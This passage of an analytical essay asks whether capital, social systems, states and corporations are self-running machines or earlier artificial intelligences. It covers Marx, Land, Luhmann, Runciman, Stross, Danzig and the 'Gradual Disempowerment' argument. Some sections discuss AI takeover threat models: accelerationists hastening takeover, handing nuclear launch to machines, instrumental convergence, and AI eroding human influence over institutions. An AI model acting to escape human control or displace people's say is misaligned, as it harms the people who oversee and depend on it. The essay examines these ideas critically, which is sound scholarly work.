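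The argument is weak where it infers less labour overall from less labour in each product. Marx notes in the same manuscript that capital cuts the labour in each object only in order to employ the most labour on the greatest number of objects. If a mill halves the labour in a yard of cloth and then sells three times as much cloth, it needs 50 per cent more labour than before. Heinrich, in *The ‘Fragment on Machines’*, calls the passage a misconception that Marx overcame in *Capital*.

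### Making work mechanical first

In the *Grundrisse*, Marx also thinks that machinery mostly arose through the division of labour, which makes workers' operations more and more mechanical until "a mechanism can step into their places". He grants that invention can also become a business and that firms can apply science directly to production.

Pasquinelli finds the same order of events in Smith and Babbage, and makes it the centre of his book *The Eye of the Master*, whose conclusion e-flux published. If that order is right, technological determinists have cause and effect the wrong way round. Pasquinelli adds that measurement plays a part in automation. Babbage saw that dividing a job into small tasks lets an owner calculate precisely what the labour for each one costs. The owner can then tell when a machine would be cheaper.

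Pasquinelli extends the story to AI through psychometrics, the statistical measurement of mental abilities. Frank Rosenblatt, who designed an early neural network called the perceptron, drew partly on statistical tools that psychometrics had brought into American psychology. On this account, machine learning automates techniques that psychologists first used to rate people. Pasquinelli calls machine learning the "automation of automation". Engineers had to build a loom around one fixed set of operations, whereas a single large model can learn to translate, describe images or imitate a driver by adjusting itself to data.

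Pasquinelli presents AI as the culmination of a long history of automation, which is a version of the completion claim. But he counts urban conflicts and anticolonial struggles among the causes of the new technologies of control, so the process he describes does not run itself. His main thesis is much more convincing for looms and tax clerks than for language models, because translators and essayists did not first break their work into mechanical steps. He could reply that their texts already contained patterns for a model to learn, but by that standard nearly everything people do is mechanical, because nearly all of it leaves patterns.

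### Land's runaway process

Nick Land keeps Marx's idea of an endless circuit but drops his expectation that workers will inherit the machines. He is the best-known advocate of *accelerationism*, which in his version holds that capitalism and technology keep speeding each other up and that nobody can control the result. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) bases this case on feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct drifts in temperature. In *positive feedback*, a change causes more of the same change, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

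In Land's loop, commerce and industry stimulate each other. For example, a wider market makes a bigger factory worth building, and the bigger factory makes cheaper goods that widen the market again. He says this circuit shows "ever greater autonomy, or automation" as it tightens. In his account, it grows for the sake of growth, and mankind is its "temporary host, not its master". d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI* reports his shorter formula, "capitalism is AI". d'Ancona also quotes a 1993 essay in which Land described the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future", and takes this to mean that AI reaches back in time to bring about its own creation. Land's claim about feedback does not depend on this backward causation, and is more plausible without it.

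Positive feedback can make a process hard to stop without giving it a purpose. Feedback makes a loudspeaker howl, but the sound has no aim, and it stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches its limit. Land can account for any slowdown by attributing it to "retardations" and "inhibitions" of the real tendency. He also says that anything able to sustain acceleration must "by essence" be capital. This lets him dismiss the left-wing accelerationists who hoped to keep the technology without the capitalism, because his definition makes their position impossible. The essay's claim that faster change leaves societies less time to decide anything is more testable, and it could be true even if capital has no aims.

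According to a 2026 critique in CounterPunch, AI development is a coercive political project of the state and a few very large firms, not a product of market forces. The article cites a Brookings report that US federal commitments to AI had risen to $7.2 billion, most of it from the Pentagon. That is well under 1 per cent of the $2.52 trillion in projected worldwide AI spending for 2026 given in the same article, so government purchases are weak evidence that the state is in the lead. The article also claims that public support has reached hundreds of billions of dollars, which would be much stronger evidence, but it gives no breakdown.

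Land now has influential readers. D'Ancona reports that the technology investor Marc Andreessen has named him a "patron saint" of techno-optimism, and that a guest on Tucker Carlson's show spent much of the interview discussing him. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes a San Francisco party in his honour, which the musician Grimes and the anti-democratic blogger Curtis Yarvin attended. D'Ancona also condemns Land's "race realism", his belief that ethnic groups differ in their average traits, which is not part of the argument about feedback. According to Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026), some of his followers ask whether to bring on an AI takeover as fast as possible. If they succeeded, their decision to try would be part of the cause, which is difficult to reconcile with a theory in which human decisions hardly matter. Land does have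 a word, "hyperstition", for ideas that help to make themselves real.

### Whether capital needs human labour

Land assumes that capital could keep growing after people no longer took part in it, but on Marx's theory it could not. In the *Grundrisse*, Marx says machinery adds to the value of a product in only two ways. It passes on the value of the labour that went into building it, and it lets workers produce the equivalent of their own keep in less time, which leaves more of the day for the owner's profit. If the mill owner dismissed all his workers and spent the whole 100 on machines and materials, only the first would remain, so the cloth would be worth 100 and there would be no surplus.

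The first mill to automate fully might still make money, since it could sell at a price set by rivals who employ people. But if every mill and every machine maker did the same, there would be no surplus to share. Capital in Marx's sense could therefore survive the loss of most workers, but it would end if AI replaced them all.

Some Marxists question the premise. Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, in *Inhuman Power* (2019), argue that Marx's reasons for denying that machines create value fit the machines of his day. They suggest that a machine with human-level general abilities might perform labour in his sense and so create value. This would make capitalism without people at least conceivable in Marxist terms.

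A defender of Marx could reply that intelligence doesn't matter. If a machine costs 100 and yields 110, competitors will build copies of it until the price of the product falls and the extra 10 disappears. They can't copy workers, so the gap between what workers add and what they earn can last. By this test, an AI that anyone could copy cheaply would count as a machine however clever it was. An AI that had to work to support itself and could refuse a job would be much harder to classify.

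Most economists do not face this problem, because they reject the labour theory of value. They explain prices by scarcity and demand, so in their view the owner of a scarce machine can profit from a mill with no workers, as long as somebody still has the income to buy the cloth.

In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, Villarreal (2026) thinks his fellow socialists have avoided the issue by dismissing artificial general intelligence, meaning machines as capable as people across all tasks, as marketing. He points out that AI systems have solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and have broken into real computer systems, though he concedes that they largely applied known techniques in new places. He expects "artificial universal machines" by 2040, an idea he borrows from a version of the labour theory of value that extends the universal machine from computation to labour. In his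 view, their arrival would lay the foundation of "a new economic logic", which sounds more like a successor to capital than its completion. His examples are good evidence that machines are taking on harder work, but a Marxist can accept all of them and still deny that this work creates value.

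## The case that social systems reproduce themselves

Marx's circuit of money depends on workers, and even Land's runaway process needs people as temporary hosts. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann (1927–1998) described the economy without counting people among its parts. His theory is the most exact attempt to treat institutions as autonomous systems in the strong sense. He took its central concept from biology, and some of the hardest objections to the theory concern his use of it.

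### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that all living things share *autopoiesis*, Greek for "self-creation". They meant that a living system produces its own elements out of its own elements. A cell turns nutrients into the molecules it consists of. Some of these molecules form a membrane, which keeps the rest close enough together to keep reacting, and the reactions replace the membrane as it wears out. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars while other firms have to build the factory.

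In *Autopoiesis* (1974), Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe presented a computer model of a minimal case. A catalyst turns particles of raw material into links, and the links join into a chain that closes around the catalyst. Links occasionally break down, but the catalyst keeps producing new ones inside the chain, and these fill the gaps.

*Autopoiesis and Critical Social Systems Theory* (2010) quotes the biologists' full definition, which has two conditions. The components must "continuously regenerate and realize the network of processes" that produced them, and they must mark the system off as a unit in space, as a membrane does for a cell. The permanent tax office meets neither condition if its components are clerks. It recruits and trains them but does not produce them, and they go home at night, so they do not mark it off in space. The office can reorganise its departments, but that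 is only self-organisation, which *Unlocking Luhmann* (Baraldi, Corsi and Esposito, 2021) distinguishes from autopoiesis because it changes a system's structure without producing its elements.

### Communications as the elements

Luhmann's solution was to change the components. In his theory, society consists of communications, and the tax office consists of its bills, reminders, assessments and decisions. A reminder makes sense only after a bill, and an appeal only after an assessment, so each communication draws on earlier ones and makes later ones possible. Each is over as soon as it happens, so the office exists only as long as new ones follow.

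Luhmann defined a communication as a combination of three selections: information, utterance and understanding. In a tax bill, the information is the sum due, and the utterance is the tax office's act of sending it. Understanding occurs when the taxpayer recognises that someone is demanding money from him, even if he misreads the sum. Baraldi and colleagues contrast communication with a rumbling stomach, which we can hear without holding anyone responsible for saying something.

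Luhmann treats thoughts and communications as different kinds of events. A person can put only words into a letter, and what happens next depends on how the recipient takes them. He therefore placed people in the *environment* of society, his term for everything outside the system, though he did not mean that they are unimportant. He rejected the part of the usual complaint about the social machine that makes people its components, as Mumford did with pyramid builders and Marx with factory hands. In Luhmann's theory, people are not parts of any social system, and they have a mental life that no institution can directly control.

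### Payments that lead to payments

The economy is the clearest application, because its elements are payments. Suppose a baker pays a miller 400 euros for flour. The miller can now pay a farmer, while the baker has 400 euros less and must sell bread before he can buy more flour. As Baraldi and colleagues explain, every payment creates an ability to pay in the recipient and an inability in the payer, who must then regain the ability to pay. The baker and the miller help keep the economy going without trying to, since the baker wants flour and the miller wants income.

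Luhmann called the basic distinction in such a system its *code*. The code of the economy is to pay or not to pay. It doesn't determine which people choose, so they use prices to decide. If frost ruins half the wheat, the loss enters the economy only when it affects payments, for example when the farmer asks 300 euros a tonne instead of 200. The miller then charges more for flour, and the baker decides whether to pay, without needing to know about the frost. Hunger likewise adds to the demand for bread only when the hungry person has money to spend.

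Marx argues that a capitalist has to get back more money than he laid out, whereas Luhmann argues that an economy only needs payments to continue, so it could shrink for decades and still reproduce itself. This makes Luhmann's theory easier to defend than Marx's or Land's, but it explains less, since it gives no reason to expect growth or automation.

### Law, and why closure is not isolation

The law's code is the distinction between legal and illegal. People usually revise a forecast that proves wrong, but a legal norm stays in force when people break it, so theft remains illegal however many people steal. Norms also have the form "if this happens, then that follows". In a case about a poisoned river, the chemists' findings count only because a norm forbids the discharge. Luhmann calls this "normative closure" and "cognitive openness" (quoted in Whitaker 1995, *The Observer #10*). A court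 can learn any fact, but only law determines its legal consequences. In the forty-year tax code, for instance, each amendment takes its legal meaning from earlier ones.

Luhmann calls a system *operationally closed* when its operations connect only with one another. In a passage reproduced in *Extracts from Luhmann*, he compares such a system to the brain, which relies on a constant supply of blood. Thinking soon stops without blood, even though blood carries no thoughts. The economy depends just as heavily on wheat, electricity and people who want bread. How far it could do without workers is a separate, practical question.

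Luhmann used *structural coupling* for a lasting dependence between systems that each go on working in their own way. Contracts couple law with the economy, and taxes couple politics with it. A tax payment is an event in both politics and the economy. The tax office records that the taxpayer has met his obligation, and he has less to spend. Parliament can raise the rate, but it can't decree whether he responds by working longer or buying less.

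Society is also coupled to human minds, which in this theory are its only contact with the physical world. Baraldi and colleagues write that "without consciousness communication is impossible." A poisoned river, for example, cannot lead to a lawsuit until somebody notices the dead fish.

Luhmann's systems come closer to strong autonomy than a drifting raft does, because a system's earlier operations limit what can come next. But their codes contain no preferences, so an economy that determines its own next steps in Luhmann's sense still has no goal. In that respect, his systems differ from *group agents*, which are organisations that form their own judgements and act on them.

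### Whether one payment makes another

Whitaker reports that by 1981 Varela was calling it a category mistake to apply his concept of autopoiesis to institutions. Varela was responding to other writers, since Luhmann's version came later, but his reasons apply to it too. He argued that societies have no boundary like a membrane, and he found it "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as producing components. He was willing to call societies autonomous, meaning that their interactions keep regenerating the same network of interactions. Maturana was more open to extending autopoiesis beyond organisms, but he insisted that "the individual is the center and motor of social phenomena".

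Luhmann's defenders reply that Varela was counting people as the components. A society can't produce people, but communications may produce communications, and a payment needs no membrane to belong to the economy. This reply deals better with the boundary than with production. A baker's payment enables a miller to pay a farmer, but the miller still has to make the payment. Luhmann answered that no system controls all the causes of its own production, which is also true of cells, since they don't make their own nutrients. But a cell's molecules assemble the next molecule, whereas a person composes the next letter. The German sociologist Peter Hejl, whose work Whitaker discusses, adds that people belong to several social systems at once and can withdraw from them.

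Scholars still disagree about whether autopoiesis extends to social systems. Cadenas and Arnold (2015), in *The Autopoiesis of Social Systems and its Criticisms*, weighed Luhmann's version against the views of the biologists and other critics. A commentary on their article, *Does Social Systems Theory Need a General Theory of Autopoiesis?*, objects that they leave unclear which concept of autopoiesis would justify the extension, or why social theory needs it. Varela's weaker concept is probably enough for most claims about institutions. For example, a pattern of payments that regenerates itself can be very hard to redirect, whether or not one payment literally produces the next.

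### Habermas and the lifeworld

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who debated Luhmann from the early 1970s, thought the theory neglected the understanding that people share. When two neighbours settle a dispute about a fence, each gives reasons, and either may persuade the other. Habermas regarded this exchange of reasons as the basic use of language. Under Luhmann's definition, by contrast, the taxpayer who misreads his bill has understood it well enough for the correspondence to continue.

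Luhmann denied that communication exists to produce agreement. A listener can accept or reject what he hears, and either response leads to more communication. If the system were set up to produce consensus, he says in *Extracts from Luhmann*, "it soon would come to an end". This explains well what keeps people talking. But Habermas also wanted to know what makes a rule deserve obedience, and Luhmann can't answer that with the code of legal and illegal.

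Habermas himself conceded a good deal to systems theory in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). He divided society into *system* and *lifeworld*. The system consists of the economy and the state administration, where money and power coordinate people without requiring them to agree. A shopper can buy bread without discussing with the baker whether the price is fair. The lifeworld is the stock of shared meanings and norms that people draw on when they bring up children or argue about politics, activities that require them to understand one another. Habermas feared that the system would "colonise" the lifeworld, as when a school starts treating pupils as administrative cases.

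He also thought influence could run the other way, through law. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he argued that public debate in ordinary language can shape legislation, which then reaches officials and firms in a form they have to take into account. This would be hard to explain if every system were closed within its own code. Luhmann could say that a new statute reaches a firm as a cost. That seems right, but it leaves out why the firm has that cost, which is that citizens argued for the statute and won.

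### Why the theory is hard to test

Luhmann himself wrote, in a passage from *Extracts from Luhmann*, that autopoiesis has "no empirical explanatory value as concept". In his foreword to the glossary by Baraldi and colleagues, he said that sociology needed new data less than it needed a new way of dealing with what it already knows. His followers claim similar benefits. *Autopoiesis in Law and Society*, a reply to a critic, says the theory gives a clearer understanding of the law's autonomy.

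This defence is reasonable for a vocabulary but weak for a theory of what drives society. If rich litigants bribe judges, researchers could measure how independent the courts are by counting how often those litigants win. But Luhmann denied that closure has degrees, so a court where money decides half the cases must be either fully closed or not closed at all, and his defenders can choose the description afterwards. Similarly, if a government rations bread in a famine without regard to price, Luhmann can classify this as politics, which makes the claim that outside events enter the economy only as prices true by definition.

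Biologists can tell when a cell has died, but Luhmann (2006) held in *System as Difference* that social theory can no longer account for death in this way and must assume continuity. If the theory assumes that societies continue, the fact that they do is not evidence for it.

### Algorithms as partners in communication

In *Artificial Communication* (2022), Elena Esposito, who co-wrote *Unlocking Luhmann*, argues that AI is socially useful because people have learned to communicate with it, not because it has learned to think like them. Luhmann's definition of communication allows for this, because understanding happens on the receiver's side and doesn't depend on the sender's real reasons, so the sender may not need any thoughts. When a music service suggests a song, the listener learns of something new and responds by playing or skipping it, and the service can use that response to choose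 the next song. Esposito also examines digital profiling and describes how the web uses lists to produce more lists.

Her argument stretches Luhmann's definition, because he required the receiver to hold someone responsible for the utterance. A listener need not believe that the service meant anything by its choice. Still, he may ask why it suggested this song, and he can respond to it, as people don't with a rumbling stomach. A language model that drafts the tax office's letters fits the definition more easily, because the taxpayer will hold the office responsible regardless of who or what wrote them.

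If Luhmann is right, the claim that AI would complete modern societies is wrong as it stands. In his theory a system is either closed or not, so the economy already reproduces itself as fully as it ever could, and AI cannot make it more complete. People were also never parts of the economy in his theory, so AI cannot complete it by removing the last of them.

AI could still change how society depends on human minds. Suppose a sensor detects the poison in the river, one program files a complaint and another replies. If that counts as communication, then consciousness is not necessary at every step, and Luhmann's followers would have to give up the claim that it is. Esposito's argument does not go this far, because in her cases a person communicates with a machine. Two purchasing programs that traded flour overnight would fit Luhmann's description of an economy, in which each payment makes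 another possible. But their transfers would count as payments only because bakers, millers and courts were prepared to treat them that way.

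## The case that states, corporations and markets are earlier artificial intelligences

Luhmann thought that the economy and the law reproduce themselves without having any goal. Several recent writers class such institutions with AI, but disagree about whether they have goals. Some treat states and corporations as artificial agents that pursue goals. Others say that markets and bureaucracies only process information, and that people see purposes in them because the results are so hard to trace to anyone. Both groups think that AI has forerunners going back centuries, but they expect quite different things from it.

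### Hobbes's artificial man

The idea of the state as an artificial agent goes back to Hobbes. In the introduction to *Leviathan*, he asked why we should not say that automata such as watches have an artificial life, since a heart is only a spring and joints are wheels. He then called the state an artificial man, bigger and stronger than a natural one, that people make for their own protection. Sovereignty is its soul, officials are its joints, reward and punishment are its nerves, and civil war is its death. To create it, each person agrees with all the others to accept the sovereign's decisions as his own. People who might otherwise fight one another can then sign a treaty or owe a debt as one body.

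Runciman takes the comparison almost literally. In a November 2023 conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis (*Lewis-Runciman transcript*), he said that the first line of *Leviathan* calls the state a robot, or in Hobbes's word an automaton. He thinks Hobbes had the wars of religion in mind and wanted a state with no passions or beliefs of its own, which would look frightening but keep people safer.

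Hobbes's text supports a weaker claim than this. He used "automata" for watches and similar engines, and the sovereign of his artificial man is a human ruler or an assembly. He explains how many people can act as one, but people still make the decisions, as when a king chooses war.

### Runciman's two Singularities

Runciman looks to later history for a state that works whoever is in charge. In *The Handover*, he argues that modern states and corporations have more in common with smart machines than with ancient Rome, although Rome was powerful and lasted longer than any state that exists today. The main difference is that people can replicate modern states and corporations, while earlier political systems were very hard to transplant. Denmark and South Korea have little in common except prosperity, and he infers that modern institutions can work regardless of the people and place.

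This extends the idea of a mechanical apparatus, implying that the tax office would work much the same in another nation as well as with other clerks. Two successes are weak evidence for this. Many countries have adopted similar constitutions and company laws with much worse results, and Runciman concedes that copying them is harder than it looks.

Runciman uses the name "First Singularity" for the transformation that followed the rise of modern states and corporations. Economies had barely grown for millennia, then took off in the past two centuries, while life expectancy more than doubled. He knows that others credit science, capitalism or luck, and claims only that states and corporations made the transformation easier. Their power also made it possible to build computers. If AI now changes human life as much again, that will be the Second Singularity, and it will happen in a world that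 states and corporations already dominate. Runciman therefore thinks we pay too much attention to how AI compares with human minds, and too little to how it will interact with these older artificial agents.

Runciman fears that states, corporations and AIs will cooperate and leave people out of their considerations. He writes that states and corporations have not yet fully escaped their human make-up, but that thinking machines may change this. He gave Lewis an example from nuclear deterrence. In a standoff, each government wants the other to believe it won't back down. An officer might have qualms about launching, so a government can make its threat more convincing by leaving the launch to a machine, and its rival then has the same reason to do so. People could plausibly lose their say this way, but the pressure comes from rivalry between states, whereas Runciman's fear was about cooperation.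 People in each government would also have to decide to hand over the launch.

The same conversation took place just after the board of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Runciman said the dismissal was a bit like being fired by ChatGPT, because the explanation probably lay in the company's odd structure. The board had only six members, so the three who worried about the dangers of AI needed just one more vote to dismiss him. But within days nearly all the staff had threatened to leave and Altman got his job back, which the company's structure doesn't explain.

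Runciman is sure that something more than the members is at work in a state or corporation, but he leaves open whether to call it a mind, a will or "a big, clunking fist". The formal argument for group agency is meant to settle that question, but he can make most of his historical case without it.

### Corporations as slow AI

The science-fiction writer Stross (2017) called corporations "very old, very slow AIs" in a talk to a computer congress in Leipzig. He dated their invention to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain began to let people register a company, for a fee, as a legal person separate from its owners. He thinks a corporation has goals and acts on them, and that it keeps employees only as long as they can do their jobs, much as a body replaces its cells. It can even dismiss its chief executive, as the film producer Harvey Weinstein's company had just done.

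Stross compares corporations with the *paperclip maximiser*, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which eventually turns all the metal in the solar system into them. Companies may make cars, brew beer or sell insurance, but they all need revenue, because a company without it goes bust or gets bought. Writers on AI risk call this pattern *instrumental convergence*, meaning that agents with different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones. Stross adds that industries can work together like a single maximiser. Cars need petrol stations, pipelines, roads and laws against jaywalking, so several industries have reason to lobby for the car. He contrasts this support for the car with the roughly one and a quarter million people who die in car accidents each year.

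A company needs only enough revenue to cover its costs, which is a much weaker requirement than maximising revenue. Marx's argument about competition would support Stross here, but only in trades where firms that grow slowly also become less profitable. Stross himself notes that a company, unlike the paperclip maximiser, has several agendas, including the wishes of "whoever is currently in the driver's seat". He also quotes the lawyer Stewart Kyd, who wrote in the 1790s that a corporation has its capacity to act "by policy of the law". A legislature that grants this capacity can also restrict it. According to Stross, the typical lifespan of a large listed American company fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20. That is a poor record if companies aim to survive, although a company's factories and most of its staff may remain after a takeover.

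Boing Boing's *llcs are slow ais* (2017) groups Stross with Ted Chiang, another science-fiction writer, who published a similar argument that month. Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with the entrepreneur Elon Musk's warning about an AI that is given the task of picking strawberries and ends up covering the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks technology companies already behave like this when they pursue market share and ignore everything else. In his view, they lack insight, the ability to notice that a goal has stopped making sense. In a passage that a reader posted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), he says we need the machines to "wake up", meaning that corporations should recognise the consequences of what they do. He also suggests that rich technologists fear AI because they imagine it behaving as they do.

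The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He points out that a fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody concludes from this that fusion plants will never exist. He adds that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the worry about AI before technology billionaires took it up. Some of Alexander's readers objected that Chiang was really writing about capitalism, which seems a fair description of the better part of Chiang's essay. A company may well behave like Musk's strawberry picker, but we can't learn from this whether a real strawberry-picking AI would be safe.

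### One price and one form

The other version of the argument draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), who argued that a complex economy depends on far more practical knowledge than any one person could hold. Farrell (2023), in *Shoggoths amongst us*, illustrates this with electric cars. A battery maker needs to know only what lithium costs, not how miners extract it.

Herbert Simon (1916–2001), a political scientist and AI pioneer, argued that people can attend to only a few things at once, so they usually settle for an option that is good enough, which he called *satisficing*. An organisation partly makes up for this by dividing a problem so that each official considers only a small part. Hayek used his argument against central planning, whereas Simon's explains why firms and ministries do so much planning internally. Neither argument requires the market or the office to have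 a purpose.

Prices and official forms both work by *coarse-graining*, which means keeping a few features of something complicated and discarding the rest, so that many different situations get the same description. This makes it possible to compare millions of cases, but nobody can reconstruct the original situation from its description.

Suppose lithium rises from 10 to 13 euros a kilo. The cause may be a flooded mine that is due to reopen in a month, or a government's ten-year ban on exports. A battery maker should run down her stock and wait in the first case, and redesign the battery in the second, but today's price could be the same in both. She can also look up the price for delivery next year. Neither price will reflect harm that nobody has to pay for, such as damage to a river near the mine.

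A tax return, for example, may have a box for the number of dependent children. A man whose grandson stays with him four nights a week has to enter 0 or 1. A rule about nights tells him which, and if he enters 1, his household looks the same to a clerk as one where a child lives all year. Two clerks can arrive at the same bill only because the form has removed everything they might have disagreed about. The man would be right to complain that the office doesn't understand his family, but it could not handle a million returns if it tried to understand each family.

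People also fight over what a coarse-graining leaves out. In a history of nineteenth-century Chicago, William Cronon describes how traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect it. Grain elevator owners could mix just enough good grain into poor grain to raise it to a higher grade and sell it for more. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how, because the system looked purely technical.

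### Information processing without a purpose

Shalizi (2010), a statistician, claims in a short blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, that the Singularity has already happened and was over by the end of 1918. He argues that the features people expect of it had appeared by then. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, life changed in disorienting ways, and markets and bureaucracies emerged as "vast, inhuman distributed systems" that process information and control things. In his view, these systems show an implacable drive to expand. He settled on "drive" because "agenda" and "purpose" seemed too human for systems that calculate constantly but are not intelligent in the way we are.

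Runciman's First Singularity covers much of the same history as Shalizi's account, but Runciman thinks the systems are agents and Shalizi thinks they are not. Shalizi's position is coherent, since positive feedback can make a process grow without giving it an aim. But he doesn't say what the feedback is, so his phrase "implacable drive" describes the spread of markets and bureaucracies without explaining why they spread or why they sometimes retreated.

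Farrell, who has worked with Shalizi on these questions, applies the idea to language models. A model takes in a huge amount of human writing and summarises which words occur with which others. Farrell classes it as a social technology alongside markets, bureaucracies and democracy, because each condenses what many people know or want into something others can use. He says they all lose information, and that prices and opinion polls may lose more than language models do. He also says that none of them can make choices on its own behalf, and he compares the mind people see in them to the one they imagine behind a Ouija board.

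This account works well for a model that answers questions. It is harder to apply to a program that receives a task, makes a plan and works around obstacles for hours, because the easiest way to predict what it will do next is to ask what would help it finish. Farrell could reply that a person set the task, as someone set the thermostat to 20 degrees. Unlike a market price, though, the program takes a series of steps that the person didn't choose.

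Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, gives the most detailed comparison. Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, says that machines, bureaucracies and markets all reduce the world to narrow inputs, such as pixels, form entries or prices, and then find patterns in them without identifying their causes. He compares this with Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses, made decades before Isaac Newton explained why. Bureaucracies command people to supply data and markets reward them for it, while machines have mostly relied on scavenged or simulated data.

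Danzig's description of AI is dated. He took the deep-learning systems of his day as his example and called insight into causes "an exclusively human power", which is hard to reconcile with the systems that have since solved open problems in mathematics. He also applies the word "intelligence" very broadly, to anything that takes in information and, in some opaque way, returns information of higher value, and he says that intelligence is "in the eye of the beholder". A market is an artificial intelligence by that standard, but we learn little from the label about what else a market has in common with a computer. The comparison is most useful where he names a specific shared feature, such as dependence on data that somebody may have distorted.

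### What to expect from AI

If institutions are artificial agents, AI is a new and faster agent in a world that already has some. Stross expects it to escape control in the ways corporations have. One way is regulatory capture, in which an agency recruits from the industry it regulates and ends up serving it. Another is changing faster than regulators respond. By the time the European Union required websites to warn people about cookies in 2011, companies had other ways to track them. Uber had operated for eight years before a European court ruled that it was a taxi service. Stross thinks software could change too fast for any law to keep up. But he also credits regulation with seat belts and crumple zones, so regulation partly worked in his own history of the car.

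The information-processing view gives us reason to expect new blind spots from AI, and disputes over who gains from them. Statisticians fit a model to do well on average, so it tends to do worse on rare cases. The grandfather with the part-time grandson may fare no better with software than with the form. Farrell thinks AI is more likely to modify markets and bureaucracies than to replace them. He sees a particular danger for administration, because people can follow the paper trail of an ordinary official decision, at least in principle, but tracing how a language model arrived at its answer is much harder.

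Danzig concludes that the first and most important dangers will come from the way bureaucracies and markets use AI. For example, a tax office with good software could compare every citizen's bank transfers with their tax return. This would reduce people's privacy even if the software didn't want anything, since the office already has the authority and the motive. Danzig expects scandal and then regulation, because that is what happened with markets. The United States created its Securities and Exchange Commission after the crash of 1929, and new rules followed the collapse of internet shares in 2001 and the financial crisis of 2008. He advises governments to treat AI systems like junior officials, with probation, regular audits and wider powers only after a good record. Engineers usually test a machine once and then approve it, which he thinks is unsuitable for a system that keeps changing.

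He also reassures readers who feel that AI is alien by pointing out that people once found markets and bureaucracies artificial and dehumanising, but stopped complaining over time. This history is probably a good guide to what people will say about AI. It is weaker evidence that the complaint was mistaken, because if Baehr is right about Weber's steel shell, people inside it would also stop complaining.

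The two views are partly compatible, and evidence could favour either in a given case. If an AI system harms people because an agency gave it a bad target or crude categories, we should look at the agency, as Danzig says. If the system pursues something that nobody in the agency asked for, comparing it to an agent becomes much more useful. The second view also fits poorly with the claim that AI would complete the machine. Farrell's newsletter, Programmable Mutter, says that we live among markets, bureaucracies and democracies by setting one against another to make some room for ourselves. On that account, there is no single machine for AI to complete, and it adds another system to an untidy collection.

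### Whether a corporation is superintelligent

Someone who fears AI far more capable than people can object that corporations are not that capable, so we can learn little about such AI from our experience with them. A corporation thinks at the speed of its members. Hiring more people helps only with work that they can divide among themselves.

Suppose a design would take one engineer 100 weeks, and 20 of those weeks are a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. If 80 engineers share the other 80 weeks of work perfectly, they finish the design in 21 weeks. With 800 engineers it still takes 20.1 weeks, because adding engineers doesn't shorten the chain. A machine as good as one engineer but ten times as fast would finish alone in 10 weeks, and 80 such machines would finish in 2.1 weeks.

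Stross acknowledges that corporations are slower than AI, which strengthens his warning. If the law took eight years to catch up with a taxi company, it will be harder to keep up with AI that can change every week. Danzig similarly notes that the controls on markets and bureaucracies developed alongside them over centuries. The difference in speed is therefore a good reason to doubt that the old controls will be enough, but the old failures are still relevant. The older institutions are also getting faster. Danzig reports that machines already initiate about three-quarters of American stock trades.

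A corporation also can't copy its best members, although it can have a brilliant engineer write a manual and train others. Software can be copied exactly, so anyone with one excellent program can run as many copies as they can afford computers for. This difference particularly affects Runciman's argument, because the plan of a finance ministry can spread from Denmark to South Korea, but each country still has to find its own capable officials. Files and procedures have always preserved some of what skilled people know, as a defender can point out, but mainly the part that somebody managed to write down.

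Finally, Alexander doubts that we are much protected by the fact that corporations consist of people, who have consciences and can refuse orders. He says everyone at Facebook knows that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it. An engineer who objects to a feature can resign, and the company will hire another. So a firm can ignore values that all its members share, which makes Chiang's and Stross's complaint more plausible.

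But the harm in Alexander's example is mild, and each employee contributes only slightly to it. People are more likely to refuse when an order is plainly terrible, and their refusal works best when many of them act together or when nobody else can do the job. OpenAI's staff could reverse the board's decision in 2023 because the company would have been worth very little without them. An officer at a missile base may be able to stop a launch by not turning a key. Runciman's nuclear example is frightening because a government might replace that officer for this very reason.

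## The case that institutions serve people only while they need them

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the point about the missile officer to whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well because they could not run without people. If AI takes over the work, people could lose their influence over all three, even if no AI rebels and nobody stages a coup. They call this loss *gradual disempowerment*.

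Its argument has six steps:

1. Large systems such as markets and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate action and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If the systems need less human work and thought, both of these influences weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
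4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may even be unable to feed themselves.

### Deliberate and implicit alignment

The paper uses "alignment" for the degree to which a system, whether a program or a state, satisfies what people want. In the example of the invented tax office, voters can elect a parliament that cuts the tax rate. This is *deliberate alignment*, which also includes strikes, boycotts and a shopper's choice between two brands. The office is also limited by its dependence on people, which nobody designed as a safeguard and which the paper calls *implicit alignment*. It needs clerks, who may leak the file or work slowly if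 a minister orders them to audit all his critics. It also needs taxpayers with incomes, so the treasury benefits when people are healthy and educated. Kulveit and colleagues suspect implicit alignment matters more than deliberate action, and think people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

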